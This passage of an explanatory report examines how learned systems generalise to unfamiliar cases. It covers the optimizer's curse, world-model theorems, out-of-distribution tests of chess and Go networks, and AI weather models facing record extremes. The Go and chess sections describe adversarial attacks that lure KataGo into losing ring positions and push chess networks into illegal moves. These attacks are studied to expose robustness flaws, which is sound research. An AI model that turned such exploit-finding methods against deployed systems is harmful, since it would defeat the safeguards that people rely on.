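instead of the true probability p. With a cost ratio of 10 and a true probability of 1 in 11, the system states 50 per cent. Sending patients to hospital whenever q exceeds 50 per cent is then exactly the right policy for that ratio, because it matches the threshold of 1 / (1 + r). However, q is no longer a calibrated probability. A doctor who reads it as one, and then applies the cost ratio again, will send far too many patients to hospital. A hospital whose cost ratio may change is better off with calibrated probabilities and a separate threshold, as long as the system has seen enough rare cases to estimate their probabilities well.

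### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Choosing between options introduces another error, even if the estimate for each option is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. An option can rank highest because it is good or because its estimate happened to be too high, so the chosen option's estimate is too high on average.

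Suppose ten options are all worth 0, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is 1.54 on average, so a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The average is 0.85 with three options and about 2 with thirty.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that, whatever the shape of the noise, the estimate for the chosen option is on average at least as high as its true value. Let i be the chosen option and j the one that is truly best. The estimate for i is at least as high as the estimate for j, or the decision maker would have chosen j. The true value of i is no higher than that of j. So the overestimate for i is at least as large as the overestimate for j, which is zero on average.

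The effect is weaker when one option is clearly better than the others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give the expected disappointment for three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. It falls from 0.85 when Δ is 0 to 0.54 when Δ is 1 and 0.07 when Δ is 3. The original paper gave 0.22 for a Δ of 1. Shared errors also reduce the effect, because an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't favour any option.

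When all ten options are worth the same, picking any of them does no harm beyond the disappointment. The choice matters if there is also a safe option that is certain to be worth 1. About 82 per cent of the time, at least one of the ten noisy estimates will exceed 1, and the decision maker will give up the safe option for one worth nothing.

Unfamiliar options make this worse. Suppose five of the ten options resemble the training data and their estimates have a noise level of 0.1, while the other five are unfamiliar and have a noise level of 1. All ten are still worth 0, but an unfamiliar one will have the highest estimate about 95 per cent of the time. A system that searches for the best action can therefore tend to choose the actions whose values it estimates least accurately.

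Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. If true values are normally distributed around an average m with standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the corrected value of an estimate V is

m + (V − m) × s² / (s² + σ²).

The noisier the estimate, the closer the corrected value is to m. If the prior is right, the option with the highest corrected value will, on average, turn out to be as good as that value. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that choosing this option is also at least as good on average as choosing by the uncorrected estimates, because an option with a reliable estimate can now beat one with a higher but noisier estimate.

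The guarantee disappears if the prior is wrong. In the example of ten worthless options, the right prior (m = 0, s = 0) corrects every estimate to 0. A prior with s = 1 only halves the estimates, leaving an average overestimate of 0.77. A very wide prior, which might seem right to someone who knows little, leaves nearly all of the original overestimate of 1.54. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions should come from, and readers raised the same objection in the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Smith and Winkler suggest estimating part of the prior from the options themselves, which works better with many comparable options than with a single unprecedented decision.

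Christiano's argument requires estimates that are not predictably too high or too low. Even if an agent's estimate for each possible successor is unbiased on its own, its estimate for the one it selects will be predictably too high. An ideal Bayesian agent with the right prior avoids this bias. A trained system corrects for it only as well as its training matches the decision at hand.

A second, independent set of estimates can correct for the curse without a prior. The decision maker chooses an option using the first set and predicts its value using the second, which played no part in the choice. Developers do this when they choose between models on one set of data and measure the chosen model's accuracy on another. Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, is prone to the curse because it updates an action's value using the highest of its own estimates for the next step. Double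 Q-learning reduces this bias by keeping two sets of estimates. A second estimate corrects the predicted value but doesn't improve the choice itself, and for an unprecedented decision there may be no independent data to produce one.

### What an agent must know to cope with change

The bounds so far assume nothing about a system's inner workings. Researchers have also studied what a system must have learned if it copes with change. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

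A causal model records which variables influence which others, and how strongly, whereas ordinary statistics only record which things occur together. A causal model can therefore predict what will happen if someone intervenes, for example by giving every patient a drug. It is one kind of *world model*, an internal representation of how a situation works that can be used to predict the results of actions.

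The theorem covers shifts that fix or alter a variable regardless of the others, such as giving everyone the drug, and random mixtures of such shifts. If the agent's regret is at most δ under all of them, its policy is enough to reconstruct the causal relationships among all the variables that affect its utility. The reconstruction is exact when δ is zero, and for small δ its errors grow in proportion to δ. The theorem holds in all but a vanishingly small set of finely balanced environments.

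It rests on three main assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that determine its payoff. This is true of most prediction and classification but not of most control tasks, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.
- The best decision depends on the distribution. Otherwise, a single fixed choice could be right everywhere and the agent would have nothing to learn.
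- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so whatever it needs to know here it would also need to know if it had to work out the shift for itself.

The proof extracts the model by watching for the point where the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent decides whether to send patients to hospital, using a cost ratio of 10, and someone wants to know the probability p that a drug causes an emergency. They offer the agent a mixture of two situations. With probability q, the patient has taken the drug. Otherwise, the patient is certain to have an emergency. The agent cannot see which applies, so the overall chance of an emergency is

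q × p + (1 − q).

An optimal agent chooses hospital whenever this probability exceeds 1/11. When q is 0, the agent always chooses hospital. As q rises, an agent that regards the drug as fairly safe will eventually switch to keeping the patient at home. If it switches when q is 0.957, p must be about 5 per cent. Repeating the procedure for patients not taking the drug shows whether the drug makes a difference, and the same method works for other variables. If the agent's choices are right in every mixture, the probabilities recovered from them must also be right.

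This requirement is much stricter than a low average error, because some of the shifts make rare conditions common. An agent can ignore a condition that affects one patient in 100,000 and still do well on average, but not in a ward where everyone has it. An agent that relied on the asthma rule would fail as soon as a shift removed the prompt treatment that made the rule accurate. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

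Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a low-regret policy for any of these shifts. But they don't show that training produces such a model. The same records can fit both X causing Y and Y causing X, and training on those records alone can't settle which is right. In that case, an agent can't have learned to handle every shift, however well it scored in training.

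### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that act over many steps. The environment stays the same while the goals vary. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as repairing a machine by doing operations in the right order. The result assumes that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. It also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and that its rules don't change over time.

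The agent's policy then determines an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given result. The error in that estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof again relies on a choice between two bets. Suppose the agent must push a sticking door 100 times, and can bet either that the door will open at most r times or that it will open more than r times. Each bet starts with a different action, so the agent's first move reveals its choice. A good agent bets on "more than r" when r is small, and switches to "at most r" when r is near the median number of openings. If it switches around r = 30, the door opens about 30 per cent of the time, and the agent's policy must contain that information.

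The proof works only if the agent is competent over long sequences. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the immediate result of its next action even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its policy, so such an agent doesn't need a world model.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an agent with δ = 0.1 can handle goals of 101 steps, the estimated probability of a result that occurs half the time is within about 0.07 of the true value. For a result with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the permitted error is about 0.0005, or 47 times the probability. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem's conditions. The permitted error falls below the probability only for goals of more than 220,000 steps. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents of limited ability need not learn low-probability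 transitions, and those may be the ones that matter in high-stakes decisions.

The guarantee does seem to hold for agents that fall short of its conditions in other ways. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

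Handling new goals also requires less knowledge than handling new environments. If two variables always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, until a change in the environment breaks the link between them. An agent could therefore handle many different goals in a familiar environment and still fail in an altered one.

Both theorems describe what a successful agent must have learned, so neither shows that any particular training method will produce such an agent. Richens and colleagues point out that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. They also stress that the model they recover is information contained in the policy, which doesn't prove that the agent uses it to plan. Researchers need to experiment on real networks to find out what they represent.

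The theorems also don't establish what goals an agent has. The first assumes a fixed utility function that the person extracting the model already knows, and the second treats the goal as an input, like a user's instruction. An agent that competently pursued a harmful goal across many shifts would need as accurate a causal model as one with a good goal, and the same model can serve any objective defined on that environment. Finding an accurate causal model in a system therefore reduces the worry that the system will misjudge what is likely, but gives no evidence about how it weighs the consequences or what it is trying to achieve.

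## Do trained networks learn rules of thumb or a model of how things work?

The theorems on world models do not establish what real networks have learned. A network may have learned a large collection of heuristics, each tied to a cue that was correlated with the right answer in training. Or it may have learned a world model that lets it predict the results of actions it has never seen.

Rules of thumb and a model of how things work can be hard to tell apart in familiar conditions. A commuter who turns left at the bakery and right at the church gets to work as reliably as one who knows the street map. But if roadworks close the street by the church, only the second commuter can plan a new route. The asthma rule in the pneumonia data was like the first commuter's directions, because it depended on conditions staying the same.

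Board games are good for testing whether a network has learned rules of thumb or a model of the game, because their rules are short and exact, a computer can check every move, and researchers can set up positions that did not appear in any training game.

### Chess with fifteen knights

Most chess programs search, meaning they try out moves and replies before choosing. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer that doesn't. It has 270 million parameters, receives a description of the board and outputs a move. It learned to imitate the move that the chess program Stockfish rated best in each of about 528 million positions, most of them from ordinary games on the website Lichess. Nobody gave it the rules, and it could choose illegal moves.

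Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million positions that can only arise after a pawn has crossed the board and become another piece, such as positions with three white queens. They then tested the network on positions of this kind, on shuffled starting line-ups, and on artificial boards with 3 to 15 white knights.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
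| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with many knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The legal-move rates are hard to explain as memory of similar boards. On the unusual puzzles, the network's only illegal moves involved pinned pieces, which a player may not move because they shield the king. It made this mistake in only 4 of the 342 positions that contained a pin. The network seems to have learned how each piece moves in a way that it can apply to new boards.

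Its choice of moves carried over less evenly. It fully solved 54.7 per cent of the unusual puzzles and 58.8 per cent of the familiar ones. These puzzles have one clearly best move and require looking only a few moves ahead. On the artificial boards, it chose one of Stockfish's ten best moves only 14 per cent of the time, so it could usually make a legal move there but rarely a good one. The low figure for starting positions matters less, because many opening moves are about equally good.

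Whole games are a harder test. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, which makes memorised openings useless, but the rules of movement and the goal stay the same. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, set to levels 0 to 4 out of 20. In standard chess, the network came third of six, just behind level 3. In Chess960, it came fifth, just behind level 1 and ahead of only level 0.

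Against people and programs on Lichess, the network did almost as well at Chess960 as at standard chess, with ratings of 1571 and 1550. The researchers suggest that human players also lose strength in Chess960 because they too rely on familiar patterns and openings. Stockfish searches for the best move the same way from any starting position.

The network did worst at Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. It lost overall to every version of the searching program it faced, but won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. As Black, it had the usual pieces but a new goal that its input didn't describe. It captured pieces anyway because captures usually help in ordinary chess, and this also served the new goal.

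### An opponent who wants an illegal move

A chess network that makes legal moves 99.9 per cent of the time could have learned the rules almost perfectly, or only habits that fail in positions the test didn't include. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for such positions. They trained 24 networks of 86 million parameters each, using six collections of games and four training methods. Unlike the network of Mészáros and colleagues, these received only the list of moves so far, so they had to keep track of the board themselves.

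Balogh and Jelasity call a network sound if it gives a legal reply to every legal sequence of moves. To test this, they had an opponent play White, always legally, and choose moves in order to provoke an illegal reply. If M(b | s, a) is the probability that the network gives to reply b after the game so far, s, and White's move a, the opponent picks the legal move a with the highest value of

max over illegal b of M(b | s, a).

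None of the 24 networks was sound. Those trained on large collections of games made legal moves in 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of ordinary test positions, but for most of the 24, at least one kind of opponent forced an illegal move in nearly every game. One of the most resistant networks, trained to predict the next move in 16 million human games, still made an illegal move in just under 40 per cent of games against the strongest attack.

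The network's resistance to attack depended on familiar openings. The test games had begun with ten moves from a training game. When they began with 60 random legal moves, the strongest attack succeeded 86 per cent of the time. Even an opponent playing random legal moves got an illegal reply in 50 per cent of games, up from 11 per cent. The researchers think a network trained on good games learns to return to familiar positions, where it rarely errs. It also has little need to distinguish illegal moves from terrible ones during training, since good players make neither.

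Balogh and Jelasity also trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from a network's internal numbers. The probes often recovered the board well, but the networks made little use of this information when choosing a move. In one attack, the opponent chose moves that would make the probe's reconstruction of the board as inaccurate as possible. The network trained on human games then made illegal moves, only 19 per cent of which would have been legal on the reconstructed board. The network therefore usually contained enough information to rule out the illegal moves it played.

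In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on records of Othello games, found that they could read the board from its internal numbers, and argued that the network used that board to choose its moves. In 2024, researchers analysed the same kind of network in a LessWrong post and concluded that it had learned a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues used the same phrase that year to describe how language models do arithmetic. They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and make certain answers more likely. The combined effect of these neurons is usually the right answer. The models in these studies are old by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence of how the newest systems do arithmetic.

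A patchwork like this can amount to a world model over the range where training has made its rules fit together. The chess results are easier to understand as a matter of degree. The rules for moving a knight carried over to boards with 15 knights, while strategy and the ability to track a long, strange game carried over much less.

### What a program gains by searching

Search lets a program check its learned evaluation of a position. A chess program that searches uses the exact rules of the game, written by a programmer, to work out which positions each move could lead to. It can therefore correctly analyze a starting position that it has never encountered. Stockfish's announcement of version 18 reports better play overall, including in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

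Many Go programs combine search with a trained neural network. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround more territory than their opponent. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, has a neural network that takes any position and estimates the probability of each possible next move and the chance of winning.

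To choose a move, KataGo builds a tree of possible continuations. It follows promising moves down the tree until it reaches a new position, evaluates that position with its network, and uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. Each pass is called a *visit*. With more visits, the choice depends less on the network's initial output for the current position and more on its evaluation of later positions, where the consequences of a move are usually clearer. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and its network is trained to predict both the move the search chooses and the winner of the game.

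*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) compares this process to AI systems simulating alternatives or reflecting on their own answers before acting. Language models that reason in writing gain a similar benefit, as in the protein experiments described earlier. The comparison is limited because KataGo searches using the exact rules of Go, while a language model reasoning about an unfamiliar emergency also has to supply the rules.

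Search also has a weakness, because it relies on the network to decide which moves to explore and how good the resulting positions are. Suppose a disaster is 20 moves away, and the network rates the positions leading to it as safe until just before it happens. If there are three plausible moves at each step, there are about 3.5 billion continuations, and the search gets little help from the network in finding the disaster among them.

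### How a weak strategy beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues found a disaster of this kind by training a second program, the attacker, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its internal numbers, and it learned only from its own moves. It started with a random network and played weaker versions of KataGo first.

The first attacker exploited a quirk in the scoring rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and end a game that KataGo was losing under those rules. A short hand-written rule stopped this. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, using about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own training, and it learned a different strategy.

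The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. Often that estimate drops only one move before the capture, when nothing can save the ring.

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is far stronger than any person, but the attacker still beat it in 97 per cent of games. The attacker won 82 per cent at a million visits and 72 per cent at ten million, though each of these two figures comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search made KataGo lose less often, but no practical amount would have removed the weakness.

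The attacker loses to amateurs at Go, but its strategy is simple enough for a person to copy. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher even won after giving KataGo a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. People have since used the strategy to beat several other leading programs, including Leela Zero and Tencent's FineArt.

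KataGo misjudged what was likely, which is one of the three ways to get a decision wrong. Its estimate of the chance of winning was badly miscalibrated for this one family of positions, but its objective was still to win and the penalty for losing had not changed.

### Three attempts at a repair

The weakness should be relatively easy to repair in Go, since the rules limit what an attacker can do and people can explain the weakness to a beginner. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

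KataGo's developers had already begun one of them in December 2022, when they started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with dangerous rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after researchers trained it further against the defended program. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website that accompanies the research, reports that a retrained attacker beat the December 2023 version in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536. The developers added examples of that attack to the training games too. Another retrained attacker then beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

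One attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. It led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where KataGo needed to take one back but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbade it. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its input marked the moves the rule forbids. As with the chess networks and their boards, the information was available but did not affect the decision.

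For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds training KataGo to resist the latest attacker and then training the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. The final program lost only a few per cent of games to the earlier attackers. But the last attacker, trained with about a quarter as much computing as the defence, won 42 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing as the defence, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so training and search together were a good defence against that attacker.

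All the attackers in the arms race used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, because a player who understands why a ring is in danger can count the empty points around it, whatever its shape. KataGo learned to handle particular kinds of ring, but that skill carried over poorly to others. This is the clearest sign in the Go research that the program had learned heuristics, whereas a person would learn the mechanism.

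The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer suggested that such networks learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that the test fails for large groups. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* also describes rings as a long-range pattern that standard Go networks misjudge. It groups them with ladders, which are zigzag chases across the board that a player has to simulate to the end.

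Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but still lost 78 per cent of games to a retrained attacker at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

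Researchers now suspect that self-play training causes the mistake. When a program plays only against copies of itself, both sides misjudge rings in the same way, so neither learns to exploit the mistake. The models in the locked-chest game had a similar problem with the hammer when it was rare in training. If self-play is the cause, the program needs more varied opponents rather than more games against itself.

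### Go programs in 2026

In July 2026, KataGo published its first official release to support transformers, with networks described in its update log as "stronger and more efficient" than all earlier ones. The main training run began moving to these networks in late August. The project rates its networks by having them play one another, which would not expose a blind spot that they all share. The vision transformer's defeat is a reason not to assume that the new design has removed this one.

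In ordinary play, Go programs remain well ahead of people. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, but with a two-stone head start in every game, the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin also had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and protecting his early lead.

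Shin lost the first game after KataGo made an unusual third move. Shin said the move made everything prepared for the match useless, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) in the newspaper 羊城晚报. Human experts also rely on familiar patterns and do worse when an opponent departs from them.

Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best programs by "playing dumb". According to the Chinese outlet 三言财经 (*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026), he described chaotic play that draws the program along and slowly wears it down, even after a nine-stone head start. This closely resembles the 2023 results, but it is weak evidence about the newest networks because Ke gave no record of games against them.

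### Weak spots found by attack and by accident

The attacker trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and steered every game towards the same flaw, so its 97 per cent win rate is not the rate at which KataGo fails in unfamiliar positions. The wins prove that the flaw exists, and the amount of computing the attacker used gives some idea of how hard the flaw is to find, but neither shows how often it would matter without an attacker.

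KataGo's two weaknesses seem to come up very rarely in ordinary play. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program heavily since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they did. Programs can also respond badly to moves that nobody found by attacking a copy of the program. In 2016, Lee Sedol won one of five games against AlphaGo with a move that, according to 羊城晚报, the program had not anticipated and that led it to make a series of elementary mistakes.

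Chess960 and the random chess openings come closer to measuring the effect of novelty alone, because nobody chose those positions to exploit a particular network. Performance declined gradually in these tests. The transformer dropped from third place to fifth, and the network trained on human games made illegal moves more often as the random opening grew longer. Random positions are still only a stand-in for unfamiliar situations that arise naturally, since those aren't produced by random shuffling.

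Which kind of evidence matters more depends on who or what produces the new case. A military opponent or a fraudster will look for weak spots and return to any that work, so the results under attack are the better guide. A new disease does not search for weak spots, and a medical system might meet a case that exposes a flaw, as the ring did in KataGo, only once in many years. A clean record in the meantime would give its developers little reassurance. KataGo had a clean record for about three years while the flaw was present, and its confidence in such positions was above 99 per cent.

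## Can learned models predict events more extreme than any they were trained on?

An opponent found KataGo's weakness by searching for it, but weather produces unfamiliar cases on its own. Forecasting is an unusually clean test of learned rules at the extremes. It has a clear objective, which is to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state. Detailed data go back decades, and each forecast can be checked within days. People's decisions don't change the outcome, whereas in the pneumonia data, prompt treatment hid the danger that asthmatic patients faced. Learned models can also be compared with strong forecasting programs that solve the equations of atmospheric motion, which apply just as well on a day hotter than any on record.

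Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physics model. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 peer-reviewed studies and reports that AI models match or beat physics models on most headline scores. Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat HRES, the ECMWF forecast that many regard as the leading physics-based one, on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. But those measures average over the whole globe and every day of the test period, so the few dangerous days barely affect them.

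A weather model only estimates what will happen, so weather studies test whether a model's estimates of what is likely are wrong, not whether a decision rule weighs consequences badly or pursues the wrong goal.

### Deleting the strongest storms

Researchers call a weather event a "gray swan" if it is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. Real gray swans are too rare to study in large numbers, so Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created artificial ones by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. They deleted every moment from 1979 to 2015 when air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly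 all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top of the scale.

Removing strong cyclones cut the training data by a quarter. To check whether any failure was due to having less data, the researchers trained another version after removing a random quarter of the data but keeping every strong cyclone. Two more versions left out strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic, and a fifth was trained on all the data. The researchers trained each version five times, which produced 25 networks, and tested them on forecasts of 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

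One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a single day in 2023. The networks that had trained on strong cyclones forecast this fairly well, though about a day late. Those trained without them predicted at first that Lee would weaken, and their forecast pressures stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days, which would have meant a moderate Category 3 storm. The results were similar for the other cyclones. Even when a forecast started from a cyclone already stronger than any in their training data, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken towards the range they had trained on.

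Ordinary tests did not reveal this failure, because all the versions were about equally accurate for global weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone paths. The failing forecasts also contained no sign that anything was wrong.

The training data still included storms outside the tropics with pressures just as low, but these did not help the network because they work by a different mechanism. They draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, and wind relates to pressure differently in the two.

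Versions of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones from one basin did much better in that basin than versions trained with no strong cyclones at all. They forecast that every test cyclone in that basin would strengthen, and many of their forecasts reached Category 5. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific cyclones, the version trained without strong Western Pacific storms did about as well as the version trained on everything. FourCastNet had learned something about strong cyclones that applied across basins.

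The deletion may have made the task harder than it would be with a real historical record. Removing every state below 988 hectopascals also removes every example of a cyclone crossing that line, so the remaining cyclones near it all stopped strengthening there or weakened. A network could reasonably learn from such data that cyclones do not get any stronger. A real record also ends at its strongest storm, but it has no such sharp cut through the middle of the range. The experiment also used FourCastNet, one of the earlier AI weather models. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to share the limitation because they learn in the same basic way, but repeating the experiment with one would take far more computing than the original, in which each network took about a week to train on four specialised processors.

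### Unprecedented rain in Dubai

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. Rainfall averaged over a square 100 km across reached 60 mm in 12 hours, almost twice the 33 mm maximum for that area in the training data of GraphCast, a learned weather model. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that GraphCast had forecast 55 mm five days ahead. Its forecast eight days ahead peaked at about 41 mm, also above the training maximum.

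GraphCast could have managed this by *extrapolation*, learning from weaker storms around Dubai how a stronger one would behave. Or it could have learned from storms of the same kind that were at least as heavy but happened elsewhere, which the researchers call *translocation*. The training data contained many such storms between 20 and 50 degrees north. The researchers also measured how much small changes in the weather at each place on Earth altered GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai. Local conditions had the most effect, but conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific also had some.

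Translocation is consistent with the cyclone experiment, but the evidence for it in the Dubai case is indirect, because a network can respond to distant weather without having learned about Dubai's rain from distant storms. A direct test would require retraining GraphCast without the comparable storms, which the researchers considered too expensive.

FuXi, another AI model, had a problem that could easily be mistaken for a failure to extrapolate. Its forecast five days ahead stayed below the local maximum of 33 mm, but one day ahead it forecast 44 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the five-day shortfall to smoothing: FuXi's training rewards low average error over long periods, and the safest way to achieve that is to blur small, intense features whose position is uncertain.

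### Record heat, cold and wind

Individual storms can mislead, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected records from around the world. They divided the land into cells about 25 km across and found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in each cell for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Values beyond these extremes counted as records, and ERA5 contains 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020. These records come from far fewer separate events, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells.

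Across all days of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and they and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, did better on wind. For record-breaking events alone, HRES beat all three at nearly every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records, and the ones they forecast were too mild. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

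They repeated the comparison for 2018, for different seasons and climates, and with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for operational use, and got the same result each time. Judging forecasts only on days that turned out to be extreme can favour a model that predicts extremes too often, so they also compared HRES with GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

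### Why a perfect forecast can look too cautious

A model's forecasts can fall further below the outcomes as days get more extreme, even if the model has no upper limit on what it can predict. Suppose the outcome is the sum of a predictable part and unpredictable noise, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. GraphCast and similar models are trained mainly on squared error, which rewards forecasting the mean. In this example, the perfect mean forecast is the predictable part.

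Now pick out only the days when the outcome was 4. It could have come from a predictable part of 4 and no noise, but a predictable part of 2 and noise of 2 is about 55 times as likely. On average,

forecast when the outcome is y = y × 1 / (1 + 1) = y / 2.

A perfect mean forecast therefore averages 2 when the outcome is 4, and 3 when the outcome is 6. The shortfall grows linearly with the outcome, as in the results for 2020, although nothing caps the forecast. The forecast is still right on average, because on days when it is 2, the outcome averages 2. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this result that does not depend on normal distributions.

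A mean forecast also predicts too few extremes. In the example, the outcome exceeds 4 about once in 430 days, but the forecast does so only about once in 32,000 days.

The forecast does not state the odds. When the predictable part is 2, the outcome has a 2.3 per cent chance of exceeding 4. A city that considers a missed heatwave 100 times worse than a false alarm should issue a warning whenever the chance of a heatwave is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. It should therefore issue a warning here, but it could not know that from a forecast of 2 alone.

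Selection explains the shape of the AI models' errors better than it explains why HRES did well. In the example, a single run of a good physics model would resemble the predictable part plus its own random noise. Such runs would exceed 4 as often as the real outcomes do, but not on the same days. On days when the outcome was 4, they would average 2, just as the mean forecast does, with a slightly larger typical error (2.35 against 2.12). So if HRES came closer on record days, it must have had some other advantage, perhaps better information about extremes or a general tendency to forecast extreme values.

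The choice of "true" weather can also give one side an advantage. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues judged AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis, which is the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts a forecast. This is standard practice, because each system is then judged against the kind of data it starts from. Van Velthoven and colleagues judged every model against both, using a coarser grid. Here are the typical errors of forecasts two days ahead for the same set of 2020 records, in degrees Celsius for heat and metres per second for wind:

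| Forecast | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

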